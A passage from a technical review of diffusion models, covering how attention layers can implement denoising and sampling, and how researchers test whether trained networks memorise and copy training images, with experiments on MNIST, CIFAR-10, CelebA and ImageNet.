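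The speed of learning also matched the theory. Training converged faster when the patterns were more equal in frequency, and its speed varied with K in the predicted direction. In a run where the rarest pattern had a proportion of 0.01, the scores for the most common pattern grew faster and fluctuated less than those for the rarest.

Training only on the lowest 40% of noise levels, with σ below about 0.8, converged faster than sampling all levels equally. According to the theory, this is because the SNR is higher at those levels. Full training still has to include the other levels, because each level has its own output scale, which can't be learned if that level never appears in training.

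### The MNIST test

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues used real images and a larger network, a diffusion transformer with six layers and four attention heads. They trained it on the handwritten digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 from MNIST, keeping all the training images of 0, 1 and 3 but only 30% of those of 2. They used a separate network to label the generated digits and tracked the Fréchet inception distance for each digit during training. The distance fell more slowly for 2, and the final samples of 2 looked worse than those of the other digits.

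This agrees with the prediction that rare patterns take longer to learn, but it is weak evidence for mean denoising. In the theory, a pattern is a type of token that recurs within an input, such as a patch of sky, whereas the rare item in the MNIST test is a whole class of images. A handwritten 2 is mostly blank background and curved strokes, which also occur in other digits, so its tokens may not be rare.

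Almost any learning method would also do worse on a class with fewer examples, whether or not it averaged similar tokens. The digit 2 may be harder to generate than the others even with equal data, and comparing digits within a single model cannot separate that difficulty from the effect of having fewer examples. The MNIST experiment measured only the quality of the generated images. Testing the mechanism would require measuring whether the transformer's attention groups similar patches and spreads evenly over them.

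### How much carries over to image models

Image patches are not all at right angles to one another as vectors. Two patches of sky in different shades, for example, are nearly parallel. This may be more of a problem for the proof than for the mechanism. If the patterns are linearly independent, some matrix W can still give every pair of different patterns a score of zero. But when two patterns are nearly parallel, their scores under W depend on the small difference between them, which noise easily hides.

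The theorem also requires both many tokens and many coordinates per token, but in an image of fixed size, increasing one reduces the other. Cutting a CIFAR-10 image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels, as in the experiment, gives 256 tokens, but each has only 12 values, so there can be at most 12 orthogonal patterns. Patches of 8 by 8 pixels give 192 values per token but only 16 tokens.

The experiment covers a narrower range of noise than the samplers of Karras and colleagues, which start at σ = 80. The theorem measures error in the predicted noise, and the error in the clean tokens is σ² times as large. This factor is at most about 5 in the experiment but 6,400 at σ = 80. At that noise level, a network could predict the noise almost perfectly without identifying any of the patterns.

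A single-layer network also has to compare noisy tokens with one another. In a deeper network, later layers can compare tokens that earlier layers have partly denoised.

Li and colleagues minimise the expected loss over the true distribution, as if every training step used new data from an unlimited supply. Memorisation cannot arise in this analysis because there is no training set, so the theorem cannot explain why real models avoid it. They leave the loss over a finite training set to future work. Their one-layer network would also be poorly suited to studying memorisation. In the synthetic experiment it has 4,146 trainable parameters, while a single clean input contains 16,384 numbers. Its output can also only combine tokens from the input it is denoising.

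## Denoising with several attention layers

One attention layer can compute a posterior mean, but a sampler needs a series of posterior means at falling noise levels. Each layer of a transformer could carry out one step of that series. *From Softmax to Score* (Rosu, Carin and Cheng, 2025) gives weights with which attention does this exactly. This shows only what attention can represent. The evidence about what models learn in training comes from small models, and for large diffusion transformers researchers have only observed how noise changes with depth.

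### One sampling step per layer

A small sampling step mixes the current noisy image with the denoiser's estimate. A transformer layer has a similar form, because it adds the output of attention to the token that entered the layer. Rosu and colleagues write their layer, which they call a kernel-weighted update, as

z′ = (1 − γ) z + γ Σ_i w_i x_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖z − x_i‖²/2σ²).

Here z is the noisy image and the x_i are stored training images, so the sum is the empirical denoiser at noise level σ. A layer that lowers the noise variance by δ has γ = δ/(2σ²). For the training set {0, 1, 3} and z = 1.2, the empirical denoiser at σ = 1 returns 0.95. A layer that lowers σ from 1 to 0.8 has δ = 0.36 and γ = 0.18, so it returns 0.82 × 1.2 + 0.18 × 0.95, or about 1.155. The sampling step described earlier gives 1.15, and the two agree more closely as the steps get smaller.

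In each attention layer, the query and key matrices are the identity divided by σ, and the value matrix is γ times the identity. Another matrix multiplies the incoming token by 1 − γ, whereas a standard transformer keeps the whole token. The layer compares tokens by squared distance, which is equivalent to using dot products if all tokens have the same length. Cross-attention takes the keys and values from the training set. Every layer uses the same training images but a smaller σ than the layer before, so six layers perform six sampling steps in a single run of the network.

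### Copies in answer to unseen images

In the experiments, each image is a single token that contains all its pixel values, so there is no attention between patches. Rosu and colleagues compared six-layer networks that used the theoretical weights with six-layer networks trained to reconstruct the clean image. They kept every matrix in the trained networks a multiple of the identity, so training adjusted only 24 numbers, which could change the noise levels and step sizes but not the method.

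They define "SNR" as the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the data, the reverse of the usual signal-to-noise ratio. Their SNRs of 3 on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10 therefore mean that the noise has three and five times the standard deviation of the images.

Rosu and colleagues found that the theoretical and trained networks gave almost identical images. Both recovered the original from a noisy training image. They produced a similar training image when given a noisy test image, and a training image when given pure noise. The empirical denoiser is expected to behave this way at low noise.

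The measurements after each layer show how the copying develops. These are for the trained CIFAR-10 network with squared-distance attention, on test images:

| Layer | Root-mean-square error | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 347 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 198 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 99.7 |
| 4 | 10.05 | 43.7 |
| 5 | 10.12 | 21.8 |
| 6 | 10.15 | 19.7 |

After the third layer, the output keeps getting more realistic but slightly less accurate, because the last layers turn a blurry average into a single training image that is not the correct one. With ordinary dot products, the trained network ended with a lower error (9.77) but a much worse distance (78.7).

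### Replacing the training set with learned tokens

Attending to the whole training set in every layer takes a lot of computation, so Rosu and colleagues replaced the training set with a small set of learned vectors, which they call witnesses. Each layer has its own witnesses, which start as randomly chosen training images. Training then adjusts them, and they need not resemble any real image. In a second version, the attention matrices are diagonal instead of multiples of the identity, so each pixel can have its own weights.

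| CIFAR-10 network | Error | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 10.08 | 21.6 |
| 20 witnesses per layer | 7.89 | 339 |
| 400 witnesses per layer | 7.23 | 219 |
| 400 witnesses, diagonal matrices | 7.04 | 162 |
| 1,000 witnesses, diagonal matrices | 7.05 | 169 |

Even 20 witnesses reduce the error on unseen images considerably, but the outputs look far less like real photographs. Rosu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between generalisation and realism. It is also expected from training under squared error, which favours a blurry average over a sharp guess. The lower error therefore shows better denoising at one noise level, but not that the network would generate good new images.

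The comparison also changes both the number of stored images and the number of trainable parameters. The witness networks store fewer images than the network they replace, but with 400 witnesses they have about 7.4 million trainable parameters instead of 24. Rosu and colleagues prove that a random subset of τ training images approximates the full average with an expected squared error of order 1/τ. However, the constant in this bound grows as the smallest exponential weight shrinks, so the bound is of little use for images at low noise.

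With diagonal matrices, each layer of the trained network also denoised a different patch of the image, with little overlap, whereas each layer in the original construction removes some noise from every pixel. Rosu and colleagues prove that attention can represent such a schedule, in which different pixels lose their noise at different times.

They also gave the network some clean images of the same class as the noisy one. On CIFAR-10, with noise ten times the variation in the data, two such images reduced the error from 134 to 10.3. The 134 is suspiciously high, since a similar network had an error of about 10 at half that noise, so the run without extra images probably failed to denoise at all. Going from two extra images to 60 only reduced the error to 9.8.

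### When every token is noisy

In these networks, the keys and values are clean images or vectors learned from them. But a self-attention layer in a deployed model has only noisy tokens to average. Rosu and colleagues also tested this case, using six layers to average a set of noisy MNIST digits with one another. The error fell with each layer and as the number of digits increased.

*Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* analyses the same situation and adds a final step. Smart and colleagues take N tokens whose clean versions are independent draws from an unknown distribution, and add Gaussian noise of known level σ to all of them. The network has to estimate every clean token, and it works as follows:

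1. Copy the noisy tokens y₁, …, y_N to z₁, …, z_N.
2. In each of L layers, replace every z_i by (1 − η) z_i + η Σ_j a_ij z_j, with a_ij proportional to exp(−β‖z_i − z_j‖²/2).
3. After the last layer, return the estimates Σ_j b_ij z_j, with b_ij proportional to exp(−‖y_i − z_j‖²/2σ²).

Stage 1 is the repeated averaging in step 2, which moves the tokens together until they resemble a sample from the clean distribution. Stage 2 is step 3, which computes a posterior mean as a single attention layer does, but with the moved tokens in place of clean examples. The query is the original noisy token, which a skip connection carries from the input to the end of the network.

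The step size η is between 0 and 1, and β sets the width of the average, which is about 1/√β. Both are the same in every layer, whereas the construction of Rosu and colleagues needs σ to decrease from one layer to the next.

### How many layers the noise requires

The average in stage 1 is the posterior mean for noise of variance 1/β when the current tokens are the only possible clean values. By Tweedie's formula, it equals z_i plus 1/β times the score of the tokens' density, where the kernel has slightly smoothed that density. Each layer therefore moves every token by η/β times this score, towards regions where tokens are dense.

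The sampling equation gives the total movement. When σ² falls by a small amount, each point moves by half that amount times the score. Removing all the noise therefore takes steps that add up to σ²/2, and since each layer contributes η/β, the number of layers is

L ≈ βσ²/2η.

With β = 20, σ² = 0.5 and η = 0.1, each layer contributes 0.005 towards a total of 0.25, so denoising takes 50 layers. Doubling the noise level σ would quadruple the number of layers.

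The depth must match the noise because the update does not stop at the clean distribution, and further layers keep pulling the tokens together until they collapse. The right depth cannot be determined from the tokens alone. For example, Gaussian tokens with variance 5 could have a clean variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, or a clean variance of 3 and a noise variance of 2. Smart and colleagues therefore supply σ to the network, and do not claim that one fixed depth suits every noise level.

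### Averages that are too wide or too narrow

The depth rule assumes a narrow average and an unlimited number of tokens. On Gaussian data, a wider average reduces the variance more slowly. If the tokens currently have variance v, averaging multiplies each one by v/(v + 1/β), and v falls at the rate 2v/(v + 1/β) instead of 2. Smart and colleagues tested this with clean variance 1, noise variance 0.25 and 5,000 tokens. At the predicted stopping point, the formula gives a remaining variance of 1.01 for β = 20, close to the clean value of 1. For β = 1 it gives 1.115, so the network has removed only about half of the noise variance. The simulations showed the same slow decline. On data with several clusters, a wide average would also mix tokens from different clusters.

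If β is too large, each token attends to too few neighbours. A token with no neighbours close enough attends only to itself and stays where it is, while tokens that lie close together merge into clumps. In the simulations, the tokens clustered too early.

The maximum β depends heavily on the number of coordinates d, because the number of neighbours within reach is proportional to N/β^(d/2). For N = 5,000 tokens and β = 20, this expression is 250 when d = 2 but about 2 × 10⁻⁷ when d = 16. The method would need far more tokens than an image contains unless the data lie close to a surface of much lower dimension.

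### Why the final step uses the original token

Stage 1 can recover the clean distribution without giving the best estimate for each token. Suppose again that the clean values are +1 and −1 with equal probability and that σ = 1. Ideally, stage 1 moves tokens at y = 0.5 and y = 3 to +1. The two tokens are then identical, although y = 0.5 was weak evidence for +1 and y = 3 was strong evidence.

Stage 2 restores the difference. When half of the moved tokens are at +1 and half are at −1, it returns each query's posterior mean, which is 0.46 for y = 0.5 and 0.995 for y = 3.

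Without stage 1, stage 2 is also biased, however many tokens there are, because the noisy tokens are more spread out than the clean data. For Gaussian data with variance 4 and σ = 1, the noisy tokens have variance 5. Treating them as clean gives an estimate of 4.17 for y = 5, when the correct answer is 4.

Smart and colleagues point out that another one-layer method does avoid it. Tweedie's formula needs only the score of the noisy data, which a narrow average can estimate. The estimate is

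y + βσ² × (average − y),

and it approaches the posterior mean if β grows slowly enough as the number of tokens increases. With β = 20 and σ² = 0.5, the factor is 10, so the formula also magnifies any error in the average tenfold. Collective denoising therefore doesn't strictly require depth if there are enough tokens.

### The mixture experiment and the recovery theorem

Smart and colleagues tested the full method on two equally common Gaussian clusters in the plane, with centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise variance was 0.5 and β was 20. They used small steps, so the depth rule predicted 200 layers instead of 50.

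Adding tokens and layers brought the error closer to the lowest possible value, and the gains levelled off near the predicted depth. Depth helped most at noise levels where a token could plausibly have come from either cluster. With a carefully chosen β and enough layers, stage 1 alone also came close to the lowest error. Adding stage 2 made the result much less sensitive to β and reduced the number of layers and tokens needed.

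The estimates remained accurate even when stage 1 had collapsed the tokens into small clumps. This is less surprising given how tight the clusters were. Once the cluster is known, the posterior mean lies only 0.01/0.51, or about 2%, of the way from the cluster's centre to the token, so a clump at the centre gives nearly the same estimate as the true cluster. Broader clusters would be a harder test because the token's position would matter more.

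The accompanying theorem applies to a continuous version of stage 1 that has infinitely many infinitesimal layers and discards tokens beyond a distance R from the origin, so it does not cover this experiment. In that version, the estimates converge to the true posterior mean, uniformly over any bounded region of inputs, if N goes to infinity first, then R, then β. The order matters because, if β went to infinity first, every token would attend only to itself and none would move.

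Smart and colleagues verify the theorem's conditions only for Gaussian clean data, where simple shrinkage is already optimal. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not determine how many tokens or layers a given accuracy requires.

These results concern what attention can represent. The weights are set by hand, with one attention head and no other kinds of layer, and Smart and colleagues state that they have not shown that trained transformers work this way.

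### Learning to use examples at every noise level

*Transformer-Based In-Context Score Operator Learning for Diffusion Models* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) trains a network to predict the score from a set of clean examples, a noisy input and the noise level. After training on many distributions, the network should be able to generate samples from a new one, given only examples of it. This extends the in-context denoising of Smart, Bietti and Sengupta from one noise level to every noise level used in sampling.

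Xu and colleagues prove that a transformer with five blocks can compute the examples' empirical denoiser exactly, except when the noise is improbably large. The same weights work for every distribution, and the noise level enters through fixed terms in the attention matrices. Only the last block uses a softmax. Depth has a different purpose here than in the construction of Rosu and colleagues, because the five blocks together compute one posterior mean and the sampler runs the whole network again at each step.

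A sampler that used this exact construction down to zero noise would return copies of the examples. Training discourages this copying because the clean version of the noisy input is a fresh draw that is not among the examples.

Their main theorem, which they also formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, bounds the error on new distributions of the same kind. One part of the bound comes from the limited number of examples, n, and falls as n^(−2/(d+6)), where d is the number of underlying dimensions of the data. For d = 10, halving this part takes 256 times as many examples. Another part falls only with the number of training distributions, so more samples from the same distributions do not reduce it.

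The theorem also excludes low noise levels. With 100 examples and d = 10, the lowest level it covers is about σ = 1.1 in the x + σz form, so it does not cover the later part of sampling, when an image gains its fine detail.

Xu and colleagues used a different design in their experiments, a convolutional network with cross-attention to the examples. They compared it with two networks that first compress the examples into a single summary. On simulated fluid flows, their network matched the distribution of values better than both, including at three viscosities outside the training range. It also did better on most measures for climate data, photographs of food and sketches. For these three datasets, however, they tested only on categories the network had seen in training, so the results do not show that it can learn a new category from examples.

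Performance declined as the categories became more varied. For sketches of the Eiffel Tower, the Fréchet inception distance rose from 122 with five training categories to 218 with 100, while the better of the two other networks went from 254 to 317.

### Noise and depth in large diffusion transformers

In large trained models, hidden representations often become cleaner with depth. In *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026), Lim, Lee and colleagues made pictures of the token values in two text-to-image transformers, PixArt-Σ and Hunyuan-DiT. The pictures are noisy at the first layer, become much cleaner towards the middle and look sharpest about three quarters of the way through. *No Other Representation Component Is Needed* (2025) reports a similar progression from coarse to fine in DiT-XL/2, a widely used image model, as depth increases and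 as noise falls.

Lim and colleagues attribute the removal of noise to attention, since independent noise partly cancels in a weighted average. The pictures are consistent with this, but other parts of the network could also remove noise. The pictures also show an average over all the channels of each token, which can hide noise in individual channels. Some information about the noise must survive, because the last layers, which the pictures omit, estimate it.

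How much noise a network has to carry through its layers depends on what it predicts. In *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026) trained 12-block transformers on ImageNet photographs cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. One network predicted the clean image and another predicted the velocity, which is the clean image minus the noise. The velocity network has to reproduce the noise in its output, so it cannot discard the noise in its earlier layers.

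The network that predicted clean images began to filter out noise at its first step, which turns each patch into a token. Noise dominates the 64 combinations of pixel values that vary least in clean patches, and only 0.04% of this step's total response went to them, compared with 7.0% in the velocity network. Simple classifiers also identified the subject of a photograph much more accurately from the clean-image network's hidden values than from the velocity network's, although this does not measure the remaining noise directly. The comparison is between a working model and a failed one, because the velocity network generated very poor images, with a Fréchet inception distance of 140 compared with 10 for the clean-image network.

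Liang and colleagues then gave the velocity network a direct path that adds a multiple of the noisy input to the output. The network's distance fell from 140 to 10. During training, the multiple approached the value at which the path supplies the whole noisy input and the transformer blocks estimate only the clean image. Smart and colleagues' two-stage method also carries the noisy input past the intermediate layers, but uses it as an attention query instead of adding it to the output.

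## Testing which target a trained model has reached

A trained network's denoiser may be close to the empirical denoiser, close to the population denoiser or far from both, and this can change with the noise level. We cannot tell which is the case just from knowing which functions attention can represent.

### Three basic tests

Researchers can narrow down the answer in three steps:

1. Add noise to training images and to unseen images from the same source, and measure the network's denoising error on each group at each noise level.
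2. Run the exact empirical denoiser on the same noisy inputs, and measure how far its outputs are from the network's.
3. Generate many images and count the near copies of training images.

Step 1 works because the population denoiser does about equally well on training and unseen images, while the empirical denoiser has the lowest possible error on training images but does badly on unseen ones at low noise. For example, with the training set {0, 1, 3} and σ = 0.3, the empirical denoiser maps an input of 1.8 to about 1.02, which is a poor estimate if the clean value was 1.8. A gap between a network's errors on training and unseen images therefore shows that it treats training images differently, but not that it will copy them. At high noise the two denoisers nearly agree, so the absence of a gap is little evidence of which one the network has learned.

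Steps 1 and 2 are linked for training images because the network's error exceeds the minimum by its mean squared distance from the empirical denoiser. A network that matches the empirical denoiser on those inputs may differ from it on others, so step 2 also needs noisy unseen images. A large distance is hard to interpret by itself because an untrained network is also far from the empirical denoiser.

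In *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 34 million parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10, from 10 images to 10,000, and compared it with the exact solution on noisy training images. With 10 images, the network came close to the exact solution. The gap widened as the training set grew, mainly near zero noise, where the exact solution becomes extremely steep, and around σ = 5.7. The second value is close to 5.9, the noise level at which the formula for independent pixels predicts that one of 50,000 training images starts to dominate the average.

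The count in step 3 depends on the definition of a copy. Many studies use the same one-third rule for distances as Dodson and colleagues. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) compares squared distances instead and leaves the threshold adjustable. The usual rule is equivalent to a threshold of 1/9 on squared distances. A threshold of 1/3 would be much looser, because it would count an image as a copy whenever its nearest neighbour is less than 58% as far away as its second nearest.

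Even if none of 256 generated images is a copy, the true rate of copying could be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The count of copies also measures only novelty, not fidelity, in Marion and Wu's terms. The Fréchet inception distance cannot replace the count. Bertrand and colleagues found that a network copying its 1,000 training images had a good distance even when they compared its samples with unseen images.

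### Which noise levels produce copies

Dodson and colleagues applied all three tests to their two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on 1,000 images and the other on 50,000. They compared both with the exact empirical denoiser for the 1,000 images.

At high noise, all three denoisers had similar errors on training and unseen images. At intermediate noise, the empirical denoiser had almost no error on training images and a large error on unseen ones. The 1,000-image network also had a larger error on unseen images than on training images, while the 50,000-image network still did well on unseen images. At low noise, the 1,000-image network no longer resembled the empirical denoiser on unseen images, even though nearly all its samples were copies.

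A more direct test is to denoise noisy unseen images in a single step and check the outputs for near copies of training images. At low noise, almost all of the empirical denoiser's outputs were such copies. For the network trained on 1,000 images, the share of copies peaked at about 26% between σ = 1.1 and σ = 5.3 and fell to almost zero at very low noise. The network trained on 50,000 images produced no copies at any noise level.

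The single-step test may peak at only 26%, even though 92.2% of the generated images are copies, because it starts from unseen images. The sampler feeds the network's estimates back into it, so small movements towards a training image can add up over several steps.

Dodson and colleagues tested which steps matter by switching from one network to the other for part of the sampling process:

| Noise levels handled by the other network | Copies, mainly 1,000-image network | Copies, mainly 50,000-image network |
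|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.14 to 8.4 | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| Below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0.0% |

The middle range covers eight of the sampler's 18 noise levels, and the network used there determines whether the result is a copy. Swapping the network at only the four levels from about 5.3 down to 1.1 had a partial effect.

Bertrand and colleagues narrowed the range with a similar experiment. They followed the exact empirical solution from pure noise down to a chosen level, then switched to a trained network. If they switched at σ = 4 or above, the final images were as new as those the network produced on its own. If they switched at σ = 1.5 or below, the images were almost the same as the training images that the exact solution would have produced. Between these levels, the sampling process becomes fixed on a particular image, and a good denoiser cannot change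 this afterwards.

### Posterior weight and coverage

Dodson and colleagues explain the three ranges with two quantities that they compute from the data alone. One is the largest posterior weight, averaged over noisy training images. When it is close to 1, the empirical denoiser returns a single training image, so a network that fits its targets well will do the same.

The other quantity, coverage, measures how often similar inputs occur in training. A random noise vector with many components has an almost fixed length. For the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the length of σz lies between 53.1σ and 57.7σ at least 98.6% of the time. Nearly all noisy versions of a training image therefore lie in a thin shell around it. Coverage is the probability that a noisy unseen image falls inside the shell of at least one training image.

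Let D be the distance from the unseen image to a training image. Adding noise increases the squared distance to about D² + 3,072σ², because the noise is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the images. The noisy image is inside the shell about half the time when D = 16σ, and more often when D is smaller. At σ = 0.2, 16σ is 3.2, or about seven shades per pixel value, and few unseen images are that close to a training image. At σ = 2, 16σ is 32, which is not far below the typical distance between two unrelated images.

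| Noise | Posterior weight | Coverage | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | Learns an average of many images |
| Intermediate | High | High | Learns to return single training images, even for unseen inputs |
| Low | High | Low | Learns to return training images only very close to them |

The memorising network differs from the empirical denoiser at low noise because training there almost never samples inputs outside the shells around the training images, even though the loss in principle determines the best output for every input. Dodson and colleagues prove that, if the shells don't overlap and training uses only inputs inside them, infinitely many functions minimise the loss. The network's architecture then determines its output elsewhere. For CIFAR-10, the shells stop overlapping below about σ = 0.2.

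The memorising network can still produce copies because its sampler moves close to a training image before the noise becomes low. From there, an ordinary denoiser and the empirical denoiser both lead to the same image.

The boundaries between the ranges are approximate because the theory predicts a transition but not its exact limits. Dodson and colleagues use a middle range of 0.06 to 5.3 instead of 0.14 to 8.4 for some of their sample pictures. They also have no theoretical explanation for why generalisation depends mainly on the middle range.

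### Leaving the middle range out of training

If the middle range of noise levels causes copying, training less on it should reduce copying. Dodson and colleagues tested this with networks trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars, and estimated that weight and coverage were both high between σ = 1 and σ = 5. They trained one network without these noise levels and compared it with a standard network and with one trained using an older remedy, which adds 2,000 pictures of random noise as a second class.

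| Training method | Copies | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.8% | 3.72 |
| Random noise as a second class | 9.0% | 2.58 |
| No training between σ = 1 and σ = 5 | 0.7% | 2.35 |

The sampler still passes through the omitted levels, so the network has to interpolate from what it learned on either side. It generates good cars, which suggests that the function changes smoothly with the noise level. The quality score warrants some caution because the 5,000 reference images were CIFAR-10's training pictures of cars, which probably include the 2,000 that the networks had seen.

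The method also reduced copying on 1,024 greyscale faces from CelebA. Copies made up 75% of the standard network's output. Omitting a quarter of the noise schedule around the estimated danger zone cut this to 9%, and omitting a tenth cut it to 43%. Image quality varied with the omitted range, and ranges in the middle gave the best balance between quality and copying.

These results support the claim that copying arises at intermediate noise levels, but they don't explain why the network trained on all 50,000 images needs no such intervention.

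### The dispute over random training targets

Each target in training is a single clean image, and these targets equal the posterior mean only on average. In *Generalization through variance*, Vastola (2025) argues that the randomness of these targets strongly affects whether diffusion models generalise.

When a network learns the score, its target is (x − y)/σ². For a given y, the covariance of this target is Cov(x|y)/σ⁴, so the target varies most in the gaps between training examples, where several examples could plausibly have produced y. For the training set {0, 1, 3} at σ = 0.3, the variance is about 123 at y = 2, halfway between two examples, but only about 0.5 at y = 1.

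A network trained on a limited number of random targets therefore tends to make its largest errors in the gaps between training examples, and these errors differ from one training run to the next. Vastola averages over training runs and shows that the errors act like extra noise in the sampler, which spreads the samples into the gaps. If the learned score is correct on average, only this extra noise keeps a typical model from reproducing its training set. Vastola derives the effect for linear models and very wide networks, and finds that a network's architecture can strengthen it.

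The argument holds only if training inputs fall in the gaps often enough to matter. Bertrand and colleagues found that they rarely do for images. For noisy CIFAR-10 images, they compared the random target with the exact average target, computed from all 50,000 training images. Below σ = 4, the two pointed in almost the same direction, because one training image had nearly all the weight. On a two-dimensional dataset, the targets remained random until much later in the process. Tests on photographs at several resolutions confirmed that the change comes earlier as the number of pixels grows.

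Direction is a lenient measure here because the target combines the clean image and the noise, and the noise makes up most of its length. With 3,072 independent pixel values, a denoiser that returned only the average image at σ = 4 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.83 with the random target, where 1 means the same direction. The posterior weights are better evidence. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Dodson and colleagues found that the largest weight averaged about 0.95 near σ = 2.25.

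Bertrand and colleagues also trained networks on less random targets, replacing the single clean image with a posterior-weighted average over 128, 256 or 1,000 training images. The average always included the image that had produced the noisy input, because leaving it out would bias the target. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the networks achieved slightly better Fréchet inception distances than with the usual targets, and the improvement was steadier when the average included more images.

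This score does not detect copying, so the training experiment alone cannot show that networks still produce new images when the targets are less random. The combined results are stronger evidence, because the sampler commits to an image between about σ = 4 and σ = 1.5, where the target is already almost unique, yet networks trained on large datasets still produce new images. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a theoretical model. The remaining randomness in that model shrinks exponentially with the number of coordinates, so any benefit of stopping training early cannot come from keeping the network from fitting random targets.

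For images, the evidence is against random targets being the main reason networks differ from the empirical denoiser. Vastola's mechanism may still matter for low-dimensional data or at high noise.

*The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) studies a different source of randomness from the one in this dispute, the fresh noise that some samplers add at every step. It compares two networks trained on separate sets of faces. Such networks often generate similar images from the same noise. The average cosine similarity between their images was 0.91 when they shared the injected noise and 0.02 when they did not. The starting noise had little effect. With shared injected noise, using different starting noise lowered the similarity only from 0.93 to 0.89.

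Changing the injected noise had the greatest effect in the middle of sampling, which agrees with the swap experiments. This result is not evidence about whether random targets matter in training, but it complicates the use of agreement between networks as a sign of generalisation. Two networks trained on only 500 butterfly pictures each also produced similar images when Emmerling and colleagues gave them the same injected noise.

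### Overfitting the loss without producing copies

A network can do better on training images than on unseen ones and still generate new images. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured the difference with a relative gap:

G(σ) = (error on unseen images − error on training images) / error on training images.

A gap of 0.1 means the error is 10% higher on unseen images than on training images. In networks from the family developed by Karras and colleagues, tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the gap was largest at intermediate noise and increased throughout training. After enough training, the error on unseen images began to rise while the error on training images continued to fall, which is overfitting in the ordinary sense.

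Kaiser and Kollmann did not measure the gap by counting copies, and they leave open how it relates to copying in the final samples. But the networks belong to a family known to produce new images. This family includes the CIFAR-10 network that made no copies in 256 attempts when Dodson and colleagues tested it.

To explain the gap, Kaiser and Kollmann analysed training points on a circle and gave the empirical denoiser an artificial error of size δ:

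D(y, σ) = (δ² y + σ² m̂(y, σ̃))/σ̃², with σ̃² = σ² + δ².

Here m̂(y, σ̃) is the empirical denoiser at the higher noise level σ̃. The formula is the exact posterior mean for training points blurred by noise of standard deviation δ. It is nearly the empirical denoiser when σ is much larger than δ, and it returns the input almost unchanged when σ is much smaller. For the training set {0, 1, 3} with y = 1.2 and σ = δ = 0.3, the formula returns 1.09, whereas the empirical denoiser returns 1.00.

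At intermediate noise, this denoiser still pulls its inputs towards training points, so its error is lower on training points than on the validation points between them. At low noise, it stops pulling, and the sampler ends near a training point instead of exactly on it. The toy model therefore reproduces both an error gap at intermediate noise and samples that are not exact copies. Increasing δ or adding training points shrinks the gap.

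The toy model is less convincing as an explanation of how real networks generate new photographs. With 3,072 pixel values and δ = 0.05, a sample would lie about 2.8 from a training image. It would look like that image with a little noise, and a near-copy test would usually count it as a copy. Real networks' errors must therefore have more structure than the toy model's.

Overfitting also need not lead to copying because the sampler may not visit the inputs on which the network has overfitted. The narrow bumps in the wide network of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues are a theoretical example, and measurements on a real network suggest the same. Kaiser and Kollmann stopped an ImageNet sampler partway, denoised its current state in one step and compared the result with real images using features from another network. These one-step estimates were less similar to both training and validation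 images than estimates made from noisy real photographs.

The overfitting was still detectable in estimates from the sampler's path, which were more similar to training images than to validation images. This gap grew with further training, but the estimates' similarity to validation images did not fall. The sampler was therefore getting closer to real images in general, and to training images faster.

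### Looking for memorisation before copies appear

If a network can store training images without reproducing them, counting copies among its generated images may detect memorisation too late. Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) call this state latent memorisation in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, and look for it in the shape of the learned score.

Around a memorised image, the score should point inwards from all sides. Its divergence, which sums the rate of change of each coordinate of the score along that coordinate's axis, should therefore be strongly negative. By Tweedie's formula, the divergence is (tr J − d)/σ², where tr J is the sum of the denoiser's slopes along the d coordinates. If the denoiser returns the same training image for every nearby input, these slopes are zero and the divergence is −d/σ². Verma and colleagues report a normalised version, between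 −1 and 1, that depends only on the score's direction. They also measure how much noise they can add to an image before the sampler fails to recover it.

They followed a network trained on 1,024 greyscale CelebA faces:

| Training steps | Event |
|---|---|
| 45,000 | Error on unseen images reaches its minimum and then rises |
| 65,000 | Divergence around training images separates from that around unseen images |
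| 90,000 | First copy appears among generated images |
| 155,000 | Copies exceed 1% |

Overfitting was visible in the loss even before the divergence changed. But finding when the loss turns requires checkpoints from the whole training run, and an auditor often has only the released model. The divergence around generated images closely followed that around training images, so Verma and colleagues propose comparing the divergence around generated images with that around unseen images, which doesn't require the training set. This comparison could mislead if generated images differ from real ones in other ways, such as being smoother.

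The delay between overfitting and copying varies between experiments. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), training and test losses diverge when copying begins. The difference may depend on the dataset, or on how carefully researchers looked for the first copy.

Verma and colleagues also tried to extract stored images by cyclic denoising. Each cycle adds a limited amount of noise to an image and runs the sampler back to a clean image, which starts the next cycle. With the exact population denoiser and a sampler that draws from the posterior, a cycle would leave the distribution of images unchanged. If copies become more common as the cycles continue, the network must therefore differ from the population denoiser.

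In one test, a network was trained on 4,096 CelebA faces until 0.1% of its ordinary samples were copies of training images. After 500 cycles at a noise level of about 0.34, more than 30% of the images were copies. Cycling also recovered training images from CelebA and CIFAR-10 networks whose ordinary samples contained no copies. With noise of about σ = 2, the CelebA images did not settle, because each cycle could move them away from any stored image.

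An image can stop changing without being a copy of a training image, so confirming a copy requires checking it against the training set. Early in CIFAR-10 training, 50.9% of the paths settled on images that matched no single training example, including stripes and nearly uniform colours. This share fell to 16.0% and then to 0.98% as training continued.

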